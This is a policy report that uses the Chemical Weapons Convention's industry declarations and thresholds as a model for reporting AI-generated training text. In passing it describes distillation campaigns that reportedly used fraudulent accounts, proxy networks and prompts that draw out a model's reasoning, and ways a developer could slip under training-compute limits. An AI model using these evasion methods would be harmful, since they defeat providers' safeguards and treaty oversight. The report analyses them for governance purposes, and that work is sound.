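# Chemical Weapons Convention production declarations as a model for reporting AI-generated text

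## The Convention's industry rules and the reason to count generated text

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires the countries bound by it, its States Parties, to destroy any they hold. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs it from The Hague. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), only four countries were outside the treaty in September 2025. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

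The Convention regulates ordinary industry, which is unusual for an arms treaty. Companies that handle more than a set quantity of certain chemicals report the amounts to their government, which passes the figures to the OPCW, and inspectors visit some of the plants. Governments might try the same method on AI-generated text. Developers now train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so an international limit on AI development that ignored this text could leave a large loophole. The comparison is worth trying because chemicals and generated text can both be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and an observer often cannot tell which by looking at the material.

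### A ban by purpose

Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a guide written during the negotiations, explains that the earlier Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans only the use of poison gas in war and leaves countries free to develop, make and stockpile it. Under the Convention, States Parties undertake never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. This applies "under any circumstances", which rules out even retaliation against a chemical attack, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

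Defining a chemical weapon was harder. The negotiators based the definition on purpose, a rule that lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient that can be used to make a toxic chemical), counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement. A plain list of poisons would have included chemicals that industry needs, such as chlorine and phosgene, which were weapons in the First World War and now go into commercial products. It would also have missed any agent invented after the signing.

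Thiodiglycol is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink that a chemist can turn into mustard agent in one step. An ink factory can lawfully hold a drum of it, but an identical drum in a weapons programme is legally a chemical weapon, even before anyone has made mustard agent from it.

Intent alone would be a weak test, because a government can always claim a good one. *Fundamental Provisions*, published by India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), describes the second condition, type and quantity, as an objective element added to the test of intent. Inspectors can ask how much solvent an ink factory needs, for example, and compare the answer with what is in the tanks. The type of chemical matters as well. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but the U.S. government gives nerve gas for capturing escaping prisoners as an example of a chemical that does not fit that purpose.

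### Why the checks reach civilian factories

A country that has destroyed its chemical weapons could make more in plants that normally produce pesticides. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, explains that nuclear weapons need a large, costly and specialised industry, while chemical agents need only commercial equipment. Nearly all the ingredients of these agents also have lawful uses in goods such as plastics, paints and medicines. Satellites help little because the outside of a factory reveals little about what it makes. Checks limited to military sites would therefore have missed the easiest way for a country to rebuild its stockpile.

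The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no such checks. Bernauer reports that by the early 1970s the United States and the United Kingdom in particular would not accept such a simple treaty for chemical weapons, partly because armies valued them more than biological weapons and had used them repeatedly. Negotiators took much longer to agree on how to check compliance, and settled the principle of mandatory international inspection only in 1987, after the Soviet Union and its allies dropped their opposition.

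By then, researchers had been working on the accounting problem for well over a decade. In *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2012) mentions an East-West working party on "phosphorus accountancy" that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute hosted between 1970 and 1972. Nerve agents such as sarin contain phosphorus, and the group studied whether tracking the element through industry could help show that a country was not making them. This was an early version of the idea at issue here, that one can police a forbidden product by keeping records of an ordinary input.

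The chemical industry supported the ban and wanted broader inspections than the diplomats had planned. The main US trade association backed a ban from 1978. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, its members no longer made chemical weapons, preferred to help shape the rules rather than have them imposed, and saw a benefit to their reputation. In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts asked negotiators to allow random inspections of every chemical plant capable of making agents or their precursors, not just the plants, most of them in Western countries, that made known dual-use chemicals. This would have spread the burden more evenly and made it riskier to hide a weapons programme in an unremarkable factory. The negotiators accepted part of the proposal, and the Convention now also covers "other chemical production facilities", which make large amounts of unlisted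 organic chemicals and could be converted to make weapons. Companies most feared losing trade secrets to inspectors, and an annex to the treaty deals with confidential information.

The OPCW has a governing conference of all States Parties, an Executive Council of 41 of them, and a Technical Secretariat, whose staff receive the declarations and carry out the inspections. The treaty binds governments, not companies, so each State Party has to pass a law to make firms comply. Each State Party also sets up a national authority, which collects declarations from companies and passes them to the OPCW. The OPCW reports that the Secretariat had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 States Parties by the end of August 2025.

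The Convention sorts the chemicals that need most attention into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin, and their closest precursors, which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals such as thiodiglycol, which have some legitimate uses but are not made in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Sweden proposed a three-tier ranking of this kind in 1985. According to Bernauer, the reasoning was that identical checks on every relevant chemical would waste resources, might be impossible, and could harm legitimate business. The criteria for listing a chemical therefore included both its danger and the effect on peaceful industry. The schedules determine how chemicals are checked, but the ban on chemical weapons also covers unlisted chemicals. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, yet attackers have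 used it as a weapon in recent years, as the OPCW notes in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*.

### Text as a raw material

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often parts of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model gets better at predicting text or completing tasks. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, as happens each time a customer asks a chatbot a question. The provider, the company that runs the model and sells or supplies its output, commonly measures and bills inference in tokens.

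Generated training data is text that one model generates and a developer then uses to train another model or a later version of the same one. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities. The student's developer does not need the teacher's parameters, because training on a large enough collection of the teacher's answers can transfer much of that ability.

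A model can gain from its own writing mostly through selection. A developer has the model attempt each of a large set of mathematics or programming problems many times. Software checks the attempts, by running the code or comparing the final answer with a known one, and discards the failures. The developer then trains the next version on the successes. If the model solves a problem once in fifty tries, the developer keeps only that attempt, which is a worked solution the model could not reliably produce before. The method is much weaker without a good filter, because the next version also learns the mistakes.

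The Convention's terms nearly fit these steps. It distinguishes the "production" of a chemical (its formation through a reaction) from "processing" (physical treatment such as purification) and "consumption" (its conversion into another chemical). For text, the counterparts would be generating it, filtering or reformatting it, and training on it. The third pairing is a poor one because consumption uses up the chemical, while a dataset remains intact after training and can be used again.

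### What a limit on training leaves open

Most proposals for international limits on AI development target large training runs, measured in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a chip performs. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 of these operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A treaty could set a ceiling on training in the same unit. It would probably not restrict inference, since ordinary commercial use of AI consists of inference.

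Suppose a treaty of that kind is in force. A provider runs its best permitted model on problems its own staff wrote, in the data centres that serve its customers, and keeps the answers that pass a check. It then trains a new model on those answers, in a run that stays below the ceiling. The new model is more capable than it would have been if trained on ordinary text with the same amount of computation. The provider has broken no limit on training, and from outside the data centres, generating the answers that made the difference looked like serving customers.

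A ceiling on training would capture little of the computation used to generate text, as a rough calculation shows. By a common rule of thumb, a model with N parameters performs about 2 × N × D operations to generate D tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need about 2 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, or 2% of the EU figure. Even if the filter discarded nine tokens in ten, producing a trillion usable tokens would take only about a fifth of that figure, and a treaty that counted training alone would include none of those operations.

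The preamble to the EU AI Act addresses part of the problem by including computation spent on synthetic data in a model's training total. But developers supply the figures themselves, and Ansari finds that none of the three jurisdictions compared (the EU, the US and the UK) had set up an independent technical means of verifying them or of checking whether anyone had used distillation to get round a threshold.

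Research on verification has mostly focused on training runs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ways to detect unauthorised training or unauthorised data centres, ten in all, and leaves unauthorised inference to future work. Training and inference are not always easy to tell apart, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state in control of its own data centres might deliberately obscure the difference. It discusses limiting the speed of the connections between chips as one remedy, though it notes numerous drawbacks. Large training runs need chips to exchange data quickly, whereas inference can get by with much less, so a limit could block training and permit inference. A further drawback for reporting generated text is that chips restricted largely to inference can still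 write training data.

Rules could instead apply at the point where a developer uses the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules on the models, data and code in large-scale AI work. Its scope includes verifying a rule on 90% of a leading model's training data, but may not include verifying that all of the data complies, because a developer could break a rule covering all the data with only a small amount of computation. A small, well-chosen share of the training text could therefore escape the check, and strictly filtered generated data is likely to be such a share.

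A serious objection to counting generated text is that text does nothing until someone trains on it, so a token count would add little if inspectors could see every training run and its inputs. Likewise, counting thiodiglycol would add little if inspectors could see every instance of its conversion to mustard. The Convention covers precursors anyway because that last step is quick and easy to hide. The same reasoning applies to text if a future treaty could not reliably monitor training runs below its ceiling, and present evidence suggests it could not monitor them very well. A count would also be relevant to stockpiling, since a State Party could observe the ceiling for years while accumulating generated data to use on the day the agreement lapsed.

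The analogy looks weakest on the quantity test. An ink factory has a plausible upper limit on the solvent it needs, but a provider with hundreds of millions of customers has a lawful explanation for almost any number of tokens.

### Earlier uses of the Convention as a model for AI

Several authors have drawn lessons for AI from the Convention, more from its institutions and inspections than from its record-keeping. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, include the OPCW among five case studies of international security agreements. Their main lesson is that an agreement needs real verification powers, which the OPCW has and the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. They also note that the OPCW reserves Executive Council seats for countries with advanced chemical industries and encourages countries to join by offering members help with peaceful chemistry.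 They are less encouraging about enforcement, citing Syria's continued use of chemical weapons after it joined.

In their paper on verification methods, Wasil and colleagues borrow more directly from the Convention. They cite OPCW visits to chemical plants as a precedent for inspecting chip factories, and they use the Convention's short-notice "challenge" inspections, which one State Party can request of another, as a model for inspecting data centres. Inspectors would count chips and computing power.

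Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, works mainly from nuclear agreements, and mentions the Convention as one of only two major post-war treaties outside the nuclear field with verification requirements. Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips would be no greater than those nuclear inspectors have managed before. An early nuclear verification system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, a finding that applies to any scheme built on declarations. Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can extend later, since the strongest nuclear arrangements all grew out of weaker ones.

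In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) cite the Convention, along with nuclear and export-control agreements, as inspiration for a system that could halt large training runs. They would act on the supply and design of chips, and they choose computation as the trigger because leading models need it and it can be measured.

None of these papers asks providers to declare how many tokens their models generate or how large their generated datasets are, and there appears to be no published proposal for such declarations modeled on the Convention. This report bases the comparison on the chemical rules, not on an existing scheme for generated text.

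## Thresholds: how much must be made before it counts

For most of the chemicals it covers, the Convention sets a yearly declaration threshold, above which a company has to report, and a higher inspection threshold, above which its plant site is open to routine visits. Parts VI to IX of the treaty's Verification Annex give these quantities. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has the rules for Schedules 1 and 3, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has those for Schedule 2. NACWC reprints the rules for other chemical production facilities.

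| Category | Example | Activity that counts | Declared above (per year) | Inspected above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Production | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protection | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, starred | BZ | Production, processing, consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | Amiton | Production, processing, consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
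| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol | Production, processing, consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many | Production | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total |
| Unlisted, with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Many pesticides | Production | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant |

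In Schedule 2 the inspection threshold is always ten times the declaration threshold, so a site between the two must declare its figures but is not routinely inspected. Schedule 1 also has ceilings. A State Party may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time, for all permitted purposes together, and may acquire no more than 1 tonne a year. It must make them at a single small facility whose reaction vessels hold at most 100 litres each, except for batches of up to 10 kg a year at other approved facilities and small amounts in laboratories.

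### Why the chemical limits differ

The Annex contains no explanation of how these numbers were chosen, but they broadly follow each chemical's danger and commercial use. Toxicity accounts for much of the difference in scale. BZ is a hallucinogen that the US military once loaded into bombs, and a dose on the order of a milligram incapacitates an adult. A kilogram is therefore roughly a million doses in theory.

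Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of mustard agent, and an army would need far more of it than the declaration threshold of one tonne. Going by the molecular weights, one tonne yields at most about 1.3 tonnes of mustard agent, and armies in the First World War fired thousands of tonnes. A site just under the threshold could supply a test programme or a terrorist attack, but even ten such sites could not supply a war. The smallest amount worth hiding, called a militarily significant quantity, is well above zero, so the threshold can be too.

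Thresholds are higher for chemicals with large commercial uses. Plastics manufacturing uses so much phosgene that a threshold of a few kilograms would cover a great deal of ordinary production and little else. Perhaps for the same reason, the Schedule 3 rules apply only to producers, so a factory that buys phosgene and consumes it does not have to declare it. Among unlisted chemicals, those containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine have a lower threshold because these elements occur in nerve agents and mustard. This criterion is crude, but anyone can check it from a chemical formula.

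Under Schedule 2, a site has to declare if it went over the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to do so in the next one. A factory that makes 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol once and then stops stays on the list for three more years, while the equipment and possibly the product are still there. Each year's production counts separately, so a site that makes 900 kg of thiodiglycol every year never has to declare it. For Schedule 3, the window is one year back and one year ahead.

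Mixtures with a low concentration of a listed chemical are generally exempt from declaration, unless the chemical is easy enough to recover, and its total weight large enough, to pose a risk to the Convention's purpose. The States Parties later set the cut-off at 30% for Schedule 3 and for part B of Schedule 2. Dilution itself gives some protection, because recovering a small percentage of solvent from a drum of ink takes equipment, energy and time.

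### How much text providers write

Anyone setting a threshold for tokens has to start from what providers already generate. Google publishes more figures on this than most. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, cites Google's figure of 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which is about 38 quadrillion (38,000 trillion) a year. Part of that passes through Google's API, the service that lets other companies' software call its models. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that the API was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 billion a minute a year earlier. At that rate, it handles about 17 quadrillion a year.

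These totals almost certainly combine the models' input with their output, and only the output can become generated training data. Input is usually much larger. A coding agent, for example, may process thousands of lines of a program before changing one. Epoch AI assumes 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens in general use, which would put Google's output at about 130 million tokens a second, or 4.2 quadrillion a year.

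The result depends heavily on the ratio of tokens read to tokens written. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), an investor research report, treats 60,000 tokens read and 12,000 written as a representative agent task. At that ratio of five to one, Google's models would write more than 6 quadrillion tokens a year. At 128 to one, Epoch AI's setting for the longest agent tasks, they would write about 0.3 quadrillion. An outsider's estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of twenty. A reporting rule could remove most of this uncertainty by requiring separate counts, which providers already keep because they charge different prices for reading and writing.

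The definition of a token would be harder to settle. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers worldwide. But according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026), China alone passed 500 trillion a day in June, or about 45 quadrillion a quarter, which is more than the worldwide estimate. Rapid growth between the two estimates may explain some of the discrepancy, and different counting rules probably explain some more.

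A tonne is also the same everywhere, but each family of models divides text into tokens in its own way. The same paragraph might be 100 tokens for one model and 130 for another, so a provider could lower its declared output by changing how it divides text, while still generating the same amount of it. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort and are a poor measure of real use.

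Some providers publish no totals. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that the October stock-market filing of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, omits token volumes. They want the US securities regulator to require companies to disclose these volumes, using a common definition of a token, just as it requires oil and gas producers to report output in common units. Their proposal is meant to inform investors, but a treaty body would also need such a definition before it could set a threshold.

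### How much text makes a useful dataset

Generated datasets vary widely in size. One of the smallest to attract attention is s1K, which Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2025. It has 1,000 questions with worked reasoning written by a Google model, roughly 5 million tokens in all. Training on it made a mid-sized open model much better at competition mathematics. In the same year, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated largely with its R1 reasoning model. If those examples averaged 5,000 tokens, the set contained 4 billion tokens.

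Larger sets are used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Hugging Face's Cosmopedia (2024), a collection of generated textbooks, articles and stories, has about 25 billion tokens. Microsoft generated about 400 billion tokens for its phi-4 model (2024). NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC (2024) includes about 1.9 trillion generated tokens, many of them rewritten web pages. These public examples are already old, and leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their own sets.

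*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) is the best account of someone collecting such data from another company's model. Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic made these attributions itself and competes with all three companies, though it describes its confidence as high. It gives no token counts. If Claude wrote 2,000 tokens per exchange, which is a guess, the three campaigns collected about 32 billion tokens, of which DeepSeek collected about 300 million.

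The table compares these sets with Google's writing at 130 million tokens a second, and prices them at an illustrative $10 per million tokens.

| Dataset | Tokens written (approximate) | Time Google would need to write as much | Cost at $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 5 million | 0.04 seconds | $50 |
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | 300 million | 2 seconds | $3,000 |
| DeepSeek's R1 examples | 4 billion | 30 seconds | $40,000 |
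| Cosmopedia | 25 billion | 3 minutes | $250,000 |
| All three campaigns against Claude | 32 billion | 4 minutes | $320,000 |
| phi-4's generated data | 400 billion | 50 minutes | $4 million |
| Nemotron-CC's generated data | 1.9 trillion | 4 hours | $19 million |

Bulk chemicals have a milder form of this problem. Phosgene producers report their output in ranges, and the ranges in the Verification Annex run past 10,000 tonnes, so the negotiators evidently expected some very large sites. A site that makes 10,000 tonnes of phosgene a year reaches the declaration threshold of 30 tonnes in about a day, and an operator could divert that amount while changing the annual figure by only 0.3%.

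For the largest datasets, a threshold works almost as well for text as it does for phosgene. A developer that discards nine tokens in ten has to generate 10 trillion to keep one trillion, and Google generates about 420 times that 10 trillion in a year. The comparison fails for smaller datasets. Google generates about 130,000 times as much text in a year as the three campaigns collected together, and more than 800 million times as much as the s1K dataset contains.

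A phosgene producer also has physical constraints. Thirty tonnes of toxic gas must be stored in tanks and moved by truck, and if the producer diverts it, the customer who was expecting it will notice that it has not arrived. An AI provider can keep a copy of every answer it delivers without its customers missing anything.

### What the text costs

At $10 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens cost $100,000. Real costs in 2026 can be higher or lower. NVIDIA's *What is the current cloud accelerator pricing landscape for LLM inference* (2026) gives a cost of two cents per million tokens for GPT-OSS-120B, a model anyone can download, on NVIDIA's own recent chips. This is a chip seller's benchmark for a fairly modest model. If the figure is accurate, 10 billion tokens cost $200 and a trillion cost $20,000.

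Stronger models cost much more. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys a software engineer about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot. At those rates, $60 and $12 per million, 10 billion tokens would cost $600,000 from Claude or $120,000 from Kimi. Both rates appear to include the charge for the text the model reads, so someone generating a dataset from short prompts would pay less. Even $600,000 is small compared with the budget of a company that trains leading models.

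A good dataset costs more than the tokens it contains, though. PitchBook calculates the cost of a completed task by multiplying the cost of one attempt by the number of attempts needed, which is 1/p for a model that succeeds with probability p. The same arithmetic applies to filtered training data. If a model solves a hard problem once in fifty tries, 10 billion tokens of correct solutions require 500 billion tokens of attempts, which cost $5 million at $10 per million tokens and $10,000 at two cents per million.

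PitchBook adds that the formula overrates cheap models, because a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again. A weak model may never solve the problems whose solutions are worth training on, no matter how little its tokens cost. Cheap text is therefore a bigger problem for a rule that counts all text than for one that counts only the valuable part, if such a rule were possible.

A developer with its own chips can generate text without a provider. Epoch AI estimates that one rack of 72 recent NVIDIA chips generates about 400,000 tokens a second when running Kimi K2.6. At that rate, one rack could produce 10 billion tokens in seven hours and a trillion in about a month. NVIDIA had sold the equivalent of about 48,000 such racks by the end of 2025. Producing a threshold quantity of a chemical generally requires a plant with pipes, tanks and staff, while a threshold quantity of text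 can come from one rack in a room full of identical racks.

### Low limits and high limits

Suppose the declaration threshold were 10 billion written tokens a year for both providers and customers. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), says in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that over 2,000 enterprises each used more than 100 billion tokens on the company's cloud in twelve months. If eight tokens were read for each one written, each enterprise would have received at least about 11 billion written tokens, which is over the threshold. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that 11,900 Anthropic customers spend more than $100,000, the price of 10 billion tokens at $10 per million.

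So two providers might account for more than 10,000 declarants, even allowing for overlap and for customers who pay higher prices. The OPCW carried out fewer than 5,000 industry inspections in 28 years. Most of the declarants would also be of no interest. The cloud customers Pichai mentions include a bank, a department store and a soft-drinks company. Even this low threshold would miss s1K, DeepSeek's R1 examples and DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude.

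A threshold of a trillion written tokens a year would exclude most ordinary businesses. Nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers processed more than a trillion tokens each, but at the same ratio, a customer that processed a trillion would receive only about 110 billion written tokens. Only the big providers and a few very heavy users would have to file declarations. Of the datasets in the table, only Nemotron-CC would be large enough to report.

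Schedule 3 counts only what chemical producers make and exempts their customers. Counting only what AI providers write, and exempting their customers, would shorten the list further. But any large provider would cross any plausible threshold almost immediately. Google would reach a trillion written tokens about two hours into January. The declaration would then list companies everyone already knows about, with a total too coarse to be much use. If a provider rounds its volume to the nearest billion tokens a minute, the rounding error alone can reach about 29 trillion written tokens a year, or fifteen times the generated part of Nemotron-CC.

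Growth would soon make any threshold outdated. The Convention's quantities have not changed since 1993, which is possible because chemical production grows slowly. Google's API volume more than quadrupled in a year, and Epoch AI finds that other indicators of demand have been growing about tenfold. A firm that now produces a tenth of the limit could exceed it next year without changing its business. The limit might have to rise to keep up with this growth, but it might also have to fall, because developers may well need less text for a given improvement as they learn to select it better.

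AI-generated text has no obvious counterpart to a militarily significant quantity of a chemical. Nobody can fight a war with a kilogram of thiodiglycol, but 5 million well-chosen tokens, such as those in s1K, can noticeably improve a model at mathematics. That does not make s1K dangerous, because its effect came partly from what the student model had already learned in pretraining, and a small dataset probably cannot make a model better than the best existing ones. No fixed number of tokens separates a harmless amount from a significant one, because a text's usefulness also depends on the model trained on it.

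### Splitting an order

A buyer can also stay below a limit by spreading use across many accounts, as in the case Anthropic described. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. At 2,000 written tokens per exchange, that is about 1.3 million tokens per account, worth $13 at the illustrative price. Epoch AI cites reports that some of Apple's engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million written tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. An engineer who used the whole allowance would get more text in one day than the average fraudulent account obtained in total, so a per-account threshold low enough to catch these accounts would also catch the engineer.

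Chemical buyers can also split orders. Ten plant sites that each process 900 kg of thiodiglycol handle 9 tonnes in total, yet none exceeds the declaration threshold. But adding a site is harder than opening a new AI account, because a site needs premises, equipment, deliveries and people who might talk, while an account needs an email address and a means of payment. According to Anthropic, the campaigns used commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude, and a new account replaced each one Anthropic banned.

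The obvious remedy is to add up the usage of all accounts under the same control. Anthropic did something similar when it linked accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing, internet addresses and other technical data. Other companies confirmed some of the links, and Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic was investigating only its own traffic, and it found the accounts by their behaviour, not their volume. A buyer's usage would be much harder to add up if it spread its orders over five providers in three countries and generated the rest with an open model on rented chips.

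One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, much like a dilute chemical mixture. The Convention can exempt dilute mixtures because recovering the chemical from them is laborious. Text is trivial to recover, since the buyer knows which requests were its own and can extract the answers with one database query. Almost no mixture of text would qualify for the exemption under the Convention's own test, which considers ease of recovery and total quantity. A reporting rule would therefore have to count all the traffic, including the unrelated requests.

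A developer could also stay under an annual limit by spreading production over several years. One that generates 9 billion tokens a year under a 10-billion limit has 27 billion after three years, and the text does not degrade. A look-back that tests each year separately would never catch this, so a rule for text would need a running total. Old text does lose some of its value. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, presumably because the older answers were no longer the best available. But text probably doesn't lose value fast enough to make a running total unnecessary.

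### Schedules for text

A defender of token reporting could reply that no single limit would work for chemicals either, which is why the Convention has schedules. The range of dataset sizes is no obstacle to a similar system for text, because the Convention's thresholds vary almost as widely. They run from 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical to 30 tonnes of phosgene, a factor of 300,000, while Nemotron-CC is about 400,000 times the size of s1K. A graded system would still need some property of the text, comparable to toxicity, that officials could use to decide which limit applies.

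Model capability is the natural basis for setting different thresholds. States Parties could test models on an agreed set of tasks and give the strongest ones the lowest threshold. Buyers behave as if capability matters. The campaigns against Claude concentrated on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive strengths, and MiniMax quickly switched to the newer model. Grading thresholds by capability would also exempt a large amount of text from reporting, because search summaries make up much of Google's output and a small, cheap model can write most of them.

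The chemical schedules work because the most dangerous chemicals have almost no lawful market, so a limit of 100 grams inconveniences only a few laboratories. The most capable AI models, by contrast, are the ones customers want most. Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Strauss and O'Reilly report from its filing, and much of what its customers buy is the same kind of coding and agent work that the distillers sought. A low threshold for the strongest models would therefore fall on the busiest part of the industry. It would also cover in-house distillation, which Anthropic describes as routine because developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

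Developers release new models every few months, so any list of models would also need frequent revision. States Parties first changed the Convention's lists of chemicals in 2019 (OPCW, *Declarations Handbook*, 2022), more than two decades after the treaty entered into force. A formula could replace the list of models. For example, the top schedule could include any model that scores within a certain distance of the best test score. But the most useful teacher may be a model that its developer has not released and outsiders have not tested, so the developer would have to volunteer the score.

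Schedules could instead follow the kind of task, with a low limit for worked solutions in mathematics and programming and a high one for translations, summaries and conversation. The Convention's rule on phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine is a precedent for such a crude marker. Here too, the valuable category would include many ordinary customers, because a program written for a bank can be identical to one written for a training set. Officials would also need someone to sort billions of exchanges by task, and it is doubtful that a reader can recognise training data from its content.

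Length is also a poor guide to the value of text within a task. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide so that the grades could be used to train another model. A grade may be only a few tokens long, so a million grades could contain less text than a thousand long solutions and would add very little to a token count.

One category does resemble Schedule 1. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and some providers show customers only a summary of them. The full chains are excellent training material, but most customers don't need them. A treaty could therefore set a very low limit on giving complete reasoning to another company, or on storing it in bulk, without disrupting much ordinary business. Companies could evade even this limit. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write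 it out step by step, which produced the restricted kind of material in an ordinary reply.

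## Declarations: what is reported and how the figures are checked

A factory above the declaration threshold for a Schedule 2 chemical reports its plans before each year and its results afterward. Its national authority sends both reports to the OPCW, along with national totals. The treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site lists what each declaration must contain. An invented factory is used here to show how the items fit together.

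### One factory's declaration

Suppose a British company made 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2025. It mixed 20 tonnes into ink in a second building on the same site, exported 15 tonnes to Germany, sold 10 tonnes to a British dye maker and had 5 tonnes left in its tank at the end of December.

Britain had to send the OPCW the company's plans by 1 November 2024, at least 60 days before the year began. The plans give the amounts the company expects to produce, process and consume, and when. The dates should be accurate to within about three months, according to the OPCW's guide for national authorities, the *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013, last revised 2022). If the company later decides to make more than it forecast, handle another Schedule 2 chemical or start up another plant, the government must report the change at least five days before the new activity begins, but nobody has to report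 a cut in output.

The results were due within 90 days of the end of the year, by 31 March 2026. They begin with the name, owner and address of the site. For each plant on the site, the company gives the building number, the main activities, whether the equipment handles only this chemical or several, and how much thiodiglycol the plant could make in a year (say 200 tonnes). The company then reports 50.0 tonnes produced, 20.0 processed, none consumed, none imported and 15.0 exported. Making ink counts as processing because the thiodiglycol does not turn into another chemical. Under purpose, the last item, the company would list ink made on the site, a sale to another firm in the same country, and direct export to Germany.

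Companies round weights to three significant figures and count only the listed chemical, so 12 tonnes of a 65% solution becomes 7.80 tonnes. They must also count a chemical that forms in one step of a process and is used up in the next if it lasts long enough to be drawn off, even if nobody does so. They may calculate this amount instead of measuring it.

The company enters all this in a secure online database that the British national authority runs. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the authority deals with about 350 organisations a year. Only nine of them filed Schedule 2 site declarations in 2025, while 253 reported smaller quantities of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. Britain uses these smaller reports for its national totals, which break down imports and exports by country but do not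 list individual shipments or companies. Other governments can ask the OPCW for the names, locations and activities of declared sites, but the treaty does not entitle them to the quantities, capacities or purposes.

The declared figures are not enough for a material balance. If the company made 50 tonnes, processed 20 and exported 15, then 15 tonnes are unaccounted for. The treaty requires no figure for the 10 tonnes sold within Britain or the 5 tonnes in the tank, although declarations for Schedule 1 chemicals do cover storage. To account for all 50 tonnes, an inspector has to visit the site and read the company's records.

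### When exporters and importers disagree

The Secretariat can check trade figures from The Hague because two governments report the same shipments. In the example, Britain reports exporting 15.0 tonnes to Germany, and Germany should report importing 15.0 tonnes from Britain. If the two figures differ by more than the declaration threshold, which is one tonne for thiodiglycol, the Secretariat writes to both governments.

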